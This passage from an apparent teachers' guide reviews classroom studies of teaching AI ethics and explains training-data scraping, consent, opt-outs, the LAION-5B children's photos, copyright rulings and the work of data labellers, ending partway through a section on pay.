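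A more serious difficulty is that the marking scheme counted answers such as "some people think that soccer is a boys' game" as misconceptions. The share of answers blaming human attitudes fell from 35.7 to 23.2 per cent. Vartiainen and colleagues concede that these answers touch on the root causes of bias. A complete explanation would say that people's habits and prejudices fill the web with pictures of boys playing football, and that the model learns from those pictures. Pupils got credit only for the second, technical part. They were also asked what harm the bias could do and to whom, but the published results don't score those answers. The study therefore shows that pupils got better at explaining the mechanism, but not whether they got better at criticising it.

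On 41 of 53 group worksheets, pupils suggested fixing a bias by changing the data, often by putting more pictures online. One group noticed that the pictures of a "woman" all looked much the same and wrote, "You should upload to the web more pictures of different kinds of women." This is sensible, but it assumes that companies are free to use whatever people upload. The pupils had just learned about scraping, so the teacher could have raised the issue of consent with a single question.

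When ethics is part of every lesson, it can't be dropped from the end of a course. The best-known early example is the AI and ethics curriculum for ages 10 to 14 that Blakeley Payne wrote at the MIT Media Lab in 2019. It combined technical exercises with activities about who gains and loses from a system. Pupils trained classifiers with Teachable Machine, a free Google tool, and filled in an ethical matrix, a grid of the people a system affects and what they care about. They also redesigned YouTube. *Designing AI Learning Experiences for K-12* (2020) reviewed the field and found only one curriculum with ethics as its main focus, which also included redesigning YouTube. Irene Lee's later middle-school curriculum, also developed at MIT, included bias, recommender systems and unintended consequences in its technical activities, according to *Transdisciplinary AI Education* (2023).

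The mixed approach is harder for teachers, who have to know enough about both the technology and the ethics to switch between them. In *Engaging Teachers to Co-Design Integrated AI Curriculum for K-12 Classrooms* (2020), teachers planned AI lessons for ordinary subjects, and every plan included some ethics. In a social studies plan, pupils would design an algorithm that sorts hairstyles into "professional" and "unprofessional", then consider whom it would hurt. The paper concluded that teachers needed more structured support to teach the ethics confidently. The technical exercise also tends to determine which ethical question pupils discuss. An exercise in sorting pictures raises the question of bias, but gives pupils no reason to ask how much electricity AI uses.

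In spring 2024 the Finnish team returned to the same classrooms, now the fifth and eighth grades, with lessons that more closely linked how a technology works to its consequences. These lessons covered social media rather than generative AI. *Classroom Activities and New Classroom Apps for Enhancing Children's Understanding* (Vartiainen, Pope and colleagues, 2024) describes two sessions totalling about four hours, again with 209 pupils. In the first, pairs built a profile of a mystery person from everyday traces such as music, searches and locations. In the second, one pupil browsed Somekone, an imitation of Instagram, while a partner's screen showed the data the app was collecting, the profile it was building and the pictures it would recommend next. The pupils finished by writing letters to decision-makers about commercial tracking.

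The researchers tested pupils before the lessons and about a week afterwards, using questions about an imaginary Instagram user called Jarmo. The share who described in detail how Instagram could work out what he is like rose from 9.8 to 30.9 per cent. The share who could explain that his recommendations depend on people with similar profiles or habits rose from 2.7 to 16.2 per cent. Pupils rated their own understanding far higher than their answers suggested. After the lessons, 91 per cent agreed that they understood how social media collects information about users, up from 65 per cent, and 80 per cent agreed that they knew how recommendations work, up from 52 per cent.

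Pupils usually wrote only a sentence or two, so some surely knew more than they showed. Even so, a teacher who asked for a show of hands would badly overestimate what the class could explain. The letters would have been the best evidence of critical thinking, but Vartiainen and colleagues report only the tests and ratings. This study had no control group either.

### Building a model

Building a small model puts pupils in the position of an AI company, because they have to decide what data to collect and whether to ask permission, and they are responsible for what the model produces. Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai ran a workshop, reported in *Building babyGPTs* (2025), of five 90-minute sessions with 35 American ninth-graders, aged 14 to 15, who had all taken at least a year of programming. Each group collected text, and a researcher used it to train a very small language model, or "babyGPT",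 for up to an hour. The paper follows three of the pupils, who wanted a model that would write Marvel screenplays.

Before the project started, the teachers asked whether it was acceptable to train a model on people's work without permission. A researcher asked the three a similar question while they were collecting scripts. One, called Optimus in the paper, said that the scripts "are copyrighted, we can't use them". Another, Dillpickle, thought that the creators should get some credit. Cyclops at first said "Sure, why not?" but later agreed that attribution was needed. They used the scripts anyway, about 80,000 tokens of them. The task more or less required them to find a lot of text quickly, and AI companies have faced much the same temptation, so it would be unfair to call their decision a failure, but it would be a good subject for the next lesson.

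The fullest study of this kind is *Building to Understand*. Sixteen teenagers aged 14 to 15 spent a week at an American science centre, four hours a day, building models that generated recipes, song lyrics, film scripts and the like. They had already attended four shorter workshops. The researchers analysed 26 hours of recordings from the last three days and identified ten technical ideas and ten ethical ones. They didn't count how often each idea came up or give the teenagers a test.

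In some cases, technical and critical ideas clearly supported each other. Mordecai, who helped to make a generator of graduation speeches, reasoned that if it made a bad decision, "we're responsible because we gave it the information it needs". He could hardly have argued this without knowing that a model learns from a collection somebody chose. The connection was less straightforward with copyright. A teenager called Drummer Boy asked a classmate who was building a lyrics generator, "What if you get sued for the other people's lyrics?" A few minutes later, he defended his own recipe generator on the grounds that anyone can find and use recipes online, although the technical facts were the same in both cases.

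Most of the talk about copyright concerned the risk of getting into trouble, not fairness to the writers. Logan was an exception, insisting that "we need permission". He applied this principle in the building project, but said he had learned it at a youth court, a restorative justice programme outside school.

Pupils may also leave with a distorted sense of scale. The teachers in the babyGPT workshop compared the class's models with GPT-4, for which they gave a figure of more than a trillion tokens, over 12 million times the size of the Marvel collection. In the science-centre workshop, the researchers measured the electricity used in training and told the teenagers that each project had taken about 0.05 kilowatt-hours, roughly a full laptop battery. The figure is concrete and memorable, but on its own it could persuade teenagers that training AI uses very little electricity. The researchers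 also discussed news articles about the environmental impact of full-sized models.

After a week of building, some of the teenagers still said that a model searches its training data for answers, sometimes alongside a more accurate account. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes a shorter technical activity, in which learners train a small model in a web browser and watch its output change from random characters to something like sentences within minutes. The researchers tested how learners explained a language model's mistakes (198 took the first test and 222 the second), which is useful to measure but is still a technical outcome.

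### Testing somebody else's model

Pupils can also investigate a finished system by giving it carefully chosen requests and looking for a pattern in the results, which researchers call auditing. Auditing resembles a science investigation and suits pupils with no programming experience. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), 17 teenagers audited image generators and search tools, and some connected their findings with their history lessons. The Finnish groups did much the same when they asked Midjourney for scientists and got "sullen old men with tornado hair and glasses".

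An audit can find stereotypes because they show in a model's output, but it can't find things that don't, such as data workers' wages or a data centre's water supply. Companies also update their models, so a request that produced an obvious stereotype in 2023 may not produce one now. Teachers should try their examples shortly before the lesson and keep some older pictures in reserve.

Pupils can see part of the consent issue in a picture generator's output, because it can imitate an artist's style. The Ryelands AI Lab, at a primary school in north-west England, used this with much younger children. *Responding to Generative AI Technologies with Research-through-Design* (Benjamin, Lindley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers taught two classes of 25 pupils aged 7 to 9 for six weekly lessons. The children made more than 2,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator,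 through a simplified website the researchers had built. For the first four weeks they mainly learned to write better prompts for a project to redesign their school. In week 5 they remade earlier pictures in the styles of artists such as Van Gogh and discussed why the model could copy a famous painter but couldn't produce a likeness of their teacher.

The researchers then told the children that some artists were angry about AI, and asked 48 of them whether it was all right to make pictures in an artist's style. Sixteen said yes, 17 said yes under certain conditions, such as the artist agreeing or being dead, and 14 said no. Those who said no talked about theft and artists' livelihoods. When the children chose which parts of the process felt like "theirs", the prompt and the finished picture were by far the most popular answers, and only one child chose the training data.

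Benjamin and colleagues conclude that practical and critical abilities developed together, and that the practical ones supported the critical ones. Their best example is a child who noticed an extra hand in a Van Gogh-style picture of schoolchildren, which started a class discussion about whether the AI knew what it was drawing. The researchers explain this by saying that by week 5 making pictures was less exciting and no longer took up all the children's attention. This is plausible, but the study had no earlier questionnaire or comparison class, and the children had heard about the angry artists just before they answered. Pupils who had never used the generator might have given the same answers after hearing the same story. The study does show that seven- to nine-year-olds can give reasons about consent, which is useful to know because most of the work on building models involves teenagers.

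### Discussion without the technology

A discussion needs no software or accounts, and a teacher of any subject can lead one. It can also start with labour or energy, without a technical exercise to introduce them. *Use Scenarios & Practical Examples of AI Use in Education* (2023) describes a Code.org lesson for ages 10 to 14 in which small groups read articles and watch videos about ethical problems in one area of AI. Each group writes at least one principle to address those problems, and the class combines the principles into "Our AI Code of Ethics".

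A class can easily produce an attractive poster this way without understanding it. "AI must be fair" and "AI should not waste water" are hard to disagree with, but a pupil who can't say where the unfairness comes from, or what the water is for, has only memorized a slogan. A good follow-up question to any principle is "What would the company have to do differently?", because pupils can't answer it without knowing something about how the company makes the system.

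The Californian project is the closest of the main studies to this approach. Ojeda-Ramirez and colleagues opened each of the five weekly sessions with a dilemma about AI before the students and teachers planned lessons. The technical input was brief, though participants tried several chatbots. Some of the sharpest thinking drew on their knowledge of things other than AI. Violeta, who was planning a unit about restaurants with her design teacher, argued that AI might handle customer service but could replace little else, "because it's all about the people that make it". Her teacher then suggested having pupils rework their restaurant plans for 2035 and decide what part AI should play. The researchers present the project as a descriptive case study and didn't test anyone, so it shows only that discussion of this quality is possible.

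A compromise is to start with an ethical dilemma and then teach the technology, which gives pupils a reason to want the technical explanation. *Constructing AI Literacy* (Busuttil, 2025), a review of hands-on AI teaching, calls this an "ethics-first" approach and credits a version of it to Magnus Kaspersen and colleagues.

### Does knowing how it works improve the criticism?

Busuttil concludes that making things is essential to AI literacy and that ethical reasoning "emerges naturally through hands-on engagement". His review can't establish this, because he searched only for studies that used hands-on or project-based methods and so had nothing to compare them with. The evidence from *Building to Understand* also counts against "naturally", since Drummer Boy was as hands-on as anyone but offered an excuse instead of ethical reasoning.

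None of the main studies compared pupils who had learned how a model works with pupils who had discussed the same issue without that knowledge. In most of them, technical understanding merely accompanied critical reasoning. The strongest case that it contributes to critical reasoning is bias, because bias comes partly from training data, and pupils who don't know about training data can't explain that part. Mordecai's argument about responsibility is a smaller example of the same thing. On consent, pupils need to know that companies copy people's work, but knowing this doesn't settle whether it is fair, and pupils readily change their minds when the work is useful to them. As the table shows, there is almost no evidence on labour and energy.

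| Study | Pupils | Teaching | Evidence | Consent | Labour | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vartiainen and colleagues, picture generators | 209, grades 4 and 7 | Three sessions, about 5 hours | Written test before and a week after | Explanation of scraping; no test of views on permission | None reported | None reported |
| Vartiainen and colleagues, social media | 209, grades 5 and 8 | Two sessions, about 4 hours | Written test and self-ratings, before and a week after | Personal data only | None reported | None reported |
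| Benjamin and colleagues | Two classes of 25, ages 7–9 | Six weekly lessons | Observation, worksheets, teacher interviews | Artists' styles | Not in the lessons | Not in the lessons |
| Morales-Navarro and colleagues, babyGPT | 35, ages 14–15; three in the case study | Five 90-minute sessions | Video and pupils' work | Permission and credit | Not in the case study | Not in the case study |
| Morales-Navarro and colleagues, science centre | 16, ages 14–15 | Five days, 4 hours a day | Video and pupils' work | Two of the ten ethical ideas | Articles about data workers; none of the ten ideas | Measurement and discussion; none of the ten ideas |
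| Ojeda-Ramirez and colleagues | Three, grade 11 | Five 90-minute sessions | Video, interviews, lesson plans | Authorship of AI art | Restaurant jobs, not data work | Costs of data centres |

Teenagers at the science-centre workshop read about data workers on the day they built their datasets and heard about energy the day after. Yet neither subject is among the ten ethical ideas that the researchers found in the teenagers' conversations. One likely reason is that neither was connected to the task. The question cards the teenagers used to examine their own projects covered matters such as data collection, discrimination and harm, but not working conditions or electricity.

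Gregory complained that cleaning his group's film scripts "was just tedious!", and Tyler thought that removing the bad words was probably the hardest thing his group had done. The researchers recorded these remarks as evidence that the teenagers understood data quality. The teenagers had also spent an afternoon on a mild version of what some data workers do for a living. A teacher could have responded to the complaint by asking what it would be like to do that all day, and what fair pay for it would be.

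Most schools would probably do best to choose the critical question first and teach only the technology it needs, in the same lesson. For a lesson on consent, pupils need to know that a model learns from copied examples. For one on labour, they need to know that people rank answers during training, and for one on energy, that a distant computer runs the model for every reply. They can learn all of this without studying artificial neurons, which took up part of the science-centre group's first day. A class with more time can build or audit a model, as long as the teacher plans when pupils will stop and ask the critical question.

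The paper exercise from *LLMs Unplugged* would need little change to include critical questions. Before counting words, each group could write at the top of its page who wrote the text and whether that person knows how the group will use it. After generating some sentences, the group could decide whether the writer should have a say in how people use those sentences. This would add perhaps ten minutes, and pupils would still have covered the first questions if the lesson overran.

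## Teaching where training data comes from and who agreed

Pupils need to know how a writer's or artist's work reached an AI company before they can judge whether that person agreed to its use. Suppose a primary school puts a pupil's drawing on its website with the caption "A green dragon guarding its eggs, by Maya, Year 4". The drawing can become training data even if nobody at the school or the company looked at it and decided that it should.

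### How a web page becomes training data

Scraping starts with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages. It takes the first address on a list, saves the page, adds every link on that page to the list and moves to the next address. If the local newspaper links to the school's website, a crawler will probably reach Maya's dragon eventually. It will usually miss pages that need a password or that no other page links to.

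The AI company can train on the school's page without crawling the school's website itself. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has saved billions of web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download the copies.

Software then filters out spam, pages in unwanted languages and pages that consist mostly of menus. With pictures, it can also measure how well each caption fits and keep only the good matches. Maya's drawing is more likely to get through because her teacher wrote a helpful caption. Next, the software removes duplicates. If 50 websites have copied the dragon drawing, the software tries to keep one copy, which makes the model less likely to reproduce it. The picture and its caption then become one training example among millions or billions.

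A class can act out how web pages are collected for training data, using a dozen numbered sheets of paper placed around the room. Each sheet has a sentence and an arrow or two, such as "go to sheet 7". One pupil follows the arrows and copies the sentences, a second crosses out the nonsense and a third removes repeats. The teacher should leave one sheet with no arrow pointing to it, so that pupils see why some pages never enter the collection.

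### What robots.txt and opt-outs can do

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away with robots.txt, a public text file that names crawlers and the parts of the site each one should not visit. A school could use this file to ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to skip its whole site. On many websites, pupils can read the file by adding "/robots.txt" to the site's address.

The file works like a "no junk mail" sticker on a letterbox. Companies that respect it will stop visiting, but it can't block a crawler that ignores it or uses a false name. In June 2026 the British news industry backed a law against deceptive scraping, following a similar proposal in New York state (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*). The file also doesn't affect copies that a crawler made last year, or copies of the dragon on other websites. Maya can't change the file herself, because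 only the people who run the site can.

An opt-out is any way of telling a company not to train on something, such as an account setting, a web form or a notice that software can read. Opt-outs have similar limits. They usually affect only future training, and people can't object unless they know that a company may be collecting their work. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), a paper from Sony AI, says that lawsuits also give creators only limited control over training data. The paper argues for opt-in, where a company must get permission first, and for permission that is more detailed than a single yes or no.

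A teacher can show the difference between opt-out and opt-in consent in a minute. In the first round, pupils who object to the class copying their drawing stand up, and the class may copy everyone else's. In the second, pupils who agree stand up, and the class may copy only theirs. Pupils who weren't listening stay seated both times, so the class may copy their drawings in the first round but not the second.

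### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

The clearest case involving children is LAION-5B, a dataset covering 5.85 billion captioned images that developers used to train image generators. LAION, a German non-profit, built it from scraped web pages. Scripps News explained that the dataset contains the captions and links to the images, which developers download separately.

In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children from at least ten states. The photos showed births, birthday parties and school presentations, and some captions or web addresses included the children's names. A month later it reported finding 190 photos of Australian children. One showed two boys, aged 3 and 4, holding paintbrushes in front of a colourful mural. The caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth.

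Human Rights Watch examined less than 0.0001 per cent of the dataset, which is fewer than 5,850 entries for each country, and called its totals a likely undercount, which is almost certainly right. Pupils should not scale up these numbers to estimate a total for the whole dataset, because Human Rights Watch did not present the entries as a random sample.

LAION confirmed on 1 June that the Brazilian photos were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data word for word or pixel for pixel, and said children and their guardians were responsible for taking photos off the internet. By 16 August it had still not confirmed the removal, according to Human Rights Watch. The photos were gone from a new version of the dataset by early September. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from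 AI Misuse* (2024) reported that the photos it had found showed 362 children in Australia and 358 in Brazil, and warned that models trained on the old version "cannot forget the now removed images".

LAION had a technical point, since a link is no use to a developer once the photo is gone. But taking a photo down doesn't delete the copies developers have already downloaded, and the families would have needed to know there was something to take down. Some had posted the photos years before LAION-5B existed. Many of the photos had few viewers, and Human Rights Watch could not find them through an ordinary online search. It could do the research only because LAION had published its dataset, while AI companies' private collections remain closed to outsiders. Older pupils could discuss whether this rewards companies for keeping their data secret.

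*A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) reports that Meta trained on public posts, including photos of children on adults' accounts. It recommends that before training, companies either get explicit consent or find and exclude children's pictures.

The mural photo is a good example for pupils of about nine and over. The teacher should describe the photo rather than look for it, and pupils should never search the dataset, because researchers have also found images of child sexual abuse in it. Human Rights Watch reported that classmates had used AI-made sexual images to harass at least 85 Brazilian girls. These cases belong in a lesson for older pupils, which the school should plan with its safeguarding staff.

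### Visible, legal, agreed to and paid for

Drummer Boy defended his recipe generator as if "people can see it" meant "people may use it". Pupils make better arguments if they ask four questions separately. Can the public see the work? Does the law allow a company to train on it? Did the person who made it, or who appears in it, agree? Did anyone pay them?

To answer the third question, pupils also need to ask what people agreed to. Maya's parents may have agreed to let the school show her drawing on its website, which is a different purpose from training a picture generator. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Research insights to help learners develop data awareness* describes lessons in which Lukas Höper and Carsten Schulte teach this as the difference between primary and secondary purposes. Their example is the test in which a website asks people to pick out pictures to prove they are not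 robots. The test's primary purpose is to keep automated programs out, but the answers can also help train image recognition.

Researchers can build a dataset with proper permission. *KidsArtBench* (2025) describes a dataset of artwork by children aged 5 to 15, mostly from schools in eastern China. The researchers obtained consent from parents and agreement from the children, using forms that explained what data they would collect, why, how they would release it and how a family could withdraw. They removed names and covered signatures before any release.

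People can be paid for the use of their work without having agreed to it, or agree and get nothing. In July 2026 a US judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between authors and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, over pirated books. Nobody had asked the authors first. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). An artist may also want their name on the work, and *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) discusses a framework that separates consent, credit and compensation.

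Permission to train AI on a work may come from someone other than the person who made it. The National Education Union's *Artificial intelligence concerns* notes that some publishers have made deals with AI companies without consulting or informing the people who work for them.

| Example | Publicly visible | Legally usable for training | Agreed to | Paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the boys at the mural | Yes, but hard to find | Unclear; privacy law matters as well as copyright | No | No |
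| Pirated books that Anthropic downloaded | On pirate websites | A judge accepted the training but not the pirated copies | No | Yes, after a lawsuit |
| News articles under a licence | Usually | Yes, within the contract | By the publisher, not always by the journalist | The publisher |
| Drawings in KidsArtBench | Only without names | Within the terms on the form | Yes, by parents and children | No payment mentioned |

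Pupils can add a row for Maya's dragon. They should find that they don't have enough information to fill it in, which is a reasonable result. They can then list who they would need to ask.

Tracing is a useful comparison for pupils who draw. One of the adults interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, contrasted tracing someone's picture with using a "base", a template that its creator offers for others to draw over. The results may look equally derivative, but only the base's creator wanted people to use their work. Some of the artists had ethical objections even to generative AI trained with consent, so pupils shouldn't assume that permission resolves every concern.

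### The law in late 2026

Teachers don't need to teach copyright law in detail, but they should avoid telling a class that AI training is simply legal or simply theft. Whether it is legal depends on the country, how the company got the work and sometimes what the model does with it.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if the company has lawful access to the material and the rights holder has not reserved that use. For online material, an opt-out that software can read has legal force. The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court is a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. On 3 November 2026 Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.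 According to Cornelißen's (2026) summary in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he nevertheless took the view that the directive's exception usually covers training, but not on material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Szpunar also thought that a chatbot that fetches news articles to answer a question may infringe publishers' rights. The court often follows such opinions but does not have to, and it has not yet ruled.

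The United Kingdom has no equivalent exception for commercial training. The government once favoured one with an opt-out, but dropped it as its preferred option on 18 March 2026. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August that it was reviewing how creators can control their work and would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee was still asking when that review would appear, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). The picture agency Getty Images lost its main copyright claim against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in 2025 and has taken it to the Court of Appeal. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself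 during the trial, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. The appeal will leave some matters open, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

American cases depend on "fair use", a defence that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 the judge in the Anthropic case found that training on books was lawful but that acquiring them from pirate websites was not. The settlement therefore paid authors for pirated copies and did not establish a general right to payment for training. Also in June 2025, another judge ruled for Meta against a group of authors but warned that in many other cases training without permission would be unlawful. In September 2026 an appeals court for the first time rejected a fair use defence in a case about AI training. The case concerned a legal search engine, not generative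 AI, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that a much larger dispute, between OpenAI and publishers including the *New York Times*, covers 10.8 million works and was awaiting a ruling in early November. The US government supports OpenAI.

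Copyright wouldn't have helped the boys at the mural much, because it normally belongs to whoever took the photo. A child's own interest in a photo falls mainly under data protection law. In the EU and the UK, this law covers information about an identifiable person, but it doesn't always require consent. A company may argue that its legitimate interest outweighs the person's, and the person may object. In July 2024 Brazil barred Meta from training on its citizens' public posts, as Information Age reported, but the regulator let Meta resume about two months later under conditions. The United States has no general federal law of this kind.

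### Training a model on paper, then withdrawing from it

This activity suits pupils of about nine and over, takes about 40 minutes and needs only paper, pens and a bag. Pupils build a model from their own sentences, and then one pupil changes her mind about letting hers be used.

1. Each pupil writes one or two short sentences on separate slips, using the word "the" once in each, and puts their name on the back. The teacher says what the class will do with the slips and asks who agrees. Anyone may say no.
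2. The class finds "the" on each slip and counts which word comes next. Suppose a group of three has four slips. Amira wrote "I fed the cat" and "We saw the cat", Ben wrote "Mum likes the cat" and Chloe wrote "I walked the dog". The count is cat 3, dog 1.
3. Pupils turn the counts into chances. After "the", the chance of "cat" is 3/4 and the chance of "dog" is 1/4. They write the four counted words on cards, put the cards in the bag and draw one to finish the sentence "I dreamed about the ...". They return the card and repeat this 20 times. They should get "cat" about 15 times, though any one group may be some way off.
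4. Amira withdraws both of her sentences. The group takes away her slips and two "cat" cards and counts again. It now has cat 1, dog 1, so the chance of "cat" has fallen from 3/4 to 1/2.
5. The teacher asks what would have happened if the group had kept the count but thrown away the slips. Nobody could have told from "cat 3" how many of the cats were Amira's.

Older pupils can count every pair of words in the original four sentences. After "I", the next word is "fed" once and "walked" once. "The" always follows either word. Starting from "I", the model has a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of writing "I fed the cat". That is Amira's sentence, word for word, although the table contains only counts. The model is equally likely to write "I walked the cat", which nobody wrote. After Amira withdraws, no count for "fed" remains, so the model can't produce her sentence.

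Removing somebody from a large neural network is much harder. Each sentence adds one to a particular place in the pupils' table, so pupils can subtract that one again. In a network, each adjustment during training depends on all the earlier ones, and no number comes from Amira's sentences alone. The reliable way to remove her sentences is to delete them from the training data and train the whole model again, which for a large model can take months and cost many millions of dollars. Researchers are developing quicker methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that these methods have removed every trace. A company can also filter the chatbot's answers, but this hides what the model learned without removing it, as if pupils left the "cat" cards in the bag and didn't read them out when they drew them.

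The effect of withdrawing text also depends on the size of the collection. Suppose a bigger collection has "the cat" three million times and "the dog" one million times. If Amira withdraws two sentences containing "the cat", the chance of "cat" following "the" falls from 75 per cent to 74.9999875 per cent. In a model trained on billions of pages, one person's withdrawal will usually make no noticeable difference.

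Pupils may conclude that withdrawing is pointless, so it helps to add a fourth child, Dev, who writes "I drew the axolotl". This gives "axolotl" a chance of 1/5 in the original group, which falls to zero if Dev withdraws. One person has little influence on common words but may have a lot on rare ones, including their own name. Large groups can also have influence, which is one reason authors and publishers bring lawsuits together.

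### How children reason about consent

Direct evidence on how children think about consent to AI training is scarce. The Ryelands study comes closest, but its question was about making pictures in an artist's style. A child could accept that and still object to a company copying the artist's pictures for training, or the other way round. The question also didn't cover the children's own drawings. The three teenagers in the babyGPT workshop are too few to show what is typical, and they wanted to use the scripts they were discussing.

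Pupils could also ask how long a company will keep someone's work. Creative workers in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* wanted to know this, and whether the company would still keep their work after they left. Many were not yet worried about AI replacing them but thought it might later, so permission they gave once could come to harm them. This concern applies even more to children, since a six-year-old who happily gives away a drawing, or whose parents agree on her behalf, may feel differently at fifteen.

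A teacher can find out how a class reasons by changing one detail of a scenario at a time. Would pupils let the school use their drawings to train a picture tool for the school? What if a company sold the tool, or paid each pupil £1? What if they could never take the drawings back? Pupils should write down an answer and a reason before they talk, because a confident classmate can change other pupils' minds. The reasons are more useful than the answers, since they show whether a pupil is thinking about money, credit, privacy or control.

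### Errors to correct in teaching materials

Generative models memorise some of their training data, but not all of it. The most common errors in teaching materials are to say that a model keeps a copy of everything it learned from, or that it learns only patterns and never memorises. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 175 million pictures from the captions of 350,000 training images, chosen because they occurred many times in the data. They found about 100 near-copies, so memorisation was rare even in a test designed to find it. In the argument over LAION-5B, LAION was therefore wrong if it meant that copying could not happen, but Human Rights Watch's warning that models "can reproduce identical copies" doesn't mean that they usually do.

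Courts have disagreed about whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled that the Stable Diffusion model did not store copies of Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that the models could reproduce.

| What materials say | A more accurate version |
|---|---|
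| "AI has read the whole internet." | Crawlers miss many pages, and filters remove many of those they find. Companies also use books and licensed material. |
| "If you delete your photo, the AI forgets it." | Deleting it may keep it out of future datasets, but it doesn't change a model that a company has already trained. |
| "robots.txt blocks AI companies." | It asks their crawlers to stay away, and some may not. |
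| "A court made Anthropic pay authors for training on their books." | Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a case about pirated copies. The judge had found the training itself lawful. |

Even careful organisations make the first of these mistakes. Human Rights Watch wrote that LAION had scraped "most of the internet", when LAION had taken its links from Common Crawl's copies, which cover only part of the web. Materials can also go out of date. The National Education Union's undated page explains scraping clearly but treats the lawsuits as pending and mentions none of the rulings since. A teacher using it could ask pupils to find one case that has ended and write an update to the page.

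## Teaching about the people who label data

Most people whose writing or photographs become training data never find out. Data workers know they are helping to build something, but they often don't know what it is or which company will sell it. One Brazilian worker surveyed by Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on how they treat workers, described recording gestures on a webcam without knowing whether the client would really use the videos to train AI.

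### What data workers do

The best-known job is labelling, in which workers draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs, type out recordings, or mark messages as friendly or angry. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, calls each label a "micro-decision" that puts human judgement into the system. Other workers write sample answers for a chatbot or rank its answers. Moderators label violent, sexual and hateful material for filters, or decide what a social media company should take down. Workers also test finished chatbots for accuracy, according to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies.

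Teachers should distinguish moderation from the other jobs. Much of the best-known evidence of psychological harm comes from people who moderated Facebook posts, so it is wrong to tell a class that everyone who labels data spends all day looking at disturbing material. But labellers can encounter it too. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, says in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that some of his projects included pictures of dead people. An AFP story in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), opens with people sorting and annotating material so that an AI system can learn to write autopsy reports.

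### How one ranking changes a chatbot

Suppose a developer wants answers that a ten-year-old can follow. A worker's screen shows the question "Why do volcanoes erupt?" and two answers. Answer A compares the gas in magma to the bubbles in a shaken bottle of lemonade. Answer B is longer and uses "viscosity" without explaining it. The worker's instructions are to check the facts first and then choose the clearer answer. The worker finds no mistakes in either and clicks on A.

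That click becomes one line in a dataset, made up of the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Engineers use many such lines to train the model that scores answers, known as the reward model. Say that it starts by giving A 1.0 and B 1.4. The usual formula turns the gap between the scores into the chance that a worker would prefer A:

1 / (1 + e^(1.4 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.40

The worker preferred A, so the software slightly adjusts the reward model's internal numbers to raise A's score relative to B's. If further training brings the scores to 1.6 for A and 0.9 for B, the predicted chance that the worker prefers A rises to about 0.67.

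The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers to new questions, perhaps about earthquakes, and further training favours the high-scoring ones. Nobody has ranked an answer about earthquakes, but a pupil who asks about them may now get a short reply with a homely comparison in it. (Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the pairs of answers.)

A habit that many workers share can change a chatbot a lot, though any one click makes very little difference. If workers in a hurry tend to pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, the chatbot will become long-winded. A class can try this without a computer. The teacher reads out two answers, pupils vote for one, and then they discuss what a model might learn from the winning answer besides accuracy.

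### How many data workers there are

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who label data. Teachers will probably come across a figure of 150 million or more, based on a World Bank estimate of between 154 and 435 million online workers. Fairwork correctly reports this estimate as covering everyone who finds work online, including translators, designers and programmers. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* presents the same estimate as 150 to 430 million "data laborers". Wegener, in *The price of our free AI tools*, writes that over 150 million people keep AI systems running. Pupils aged about 13 can compare the three versions and find where the meaning changed.

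GIZ's report says only that there are millions of data labellers, which is probably the safest wording for a lesson. Oxford Economics counted nearly 200,000 people with earning opportunities in the American industry and another 9,000 full-time jobs, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025). Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, commissioned that study.

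In a survey by Raymond (2026), 74 per cent of data workers were aged 18 to 34, and three in four depended on platforms to earn enough to pay their bills. Men made up 76 per cent of that sample, but He (2026), in *Annotating with care, for care*, studied a rural Chinese county where over 70 per cent of the annotators were women.

### Pay, contracts and harm

Some data workers earn $2 an hour, while others earn at least a hundred times as much. In *An AI job boom*, Yang (2026) reports having interviewed ten workers in China and Australia so far. Most did general labelling, for as little as A$6 a day. Specialists with doctorates or similar qualifications could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but such tasks were rare.

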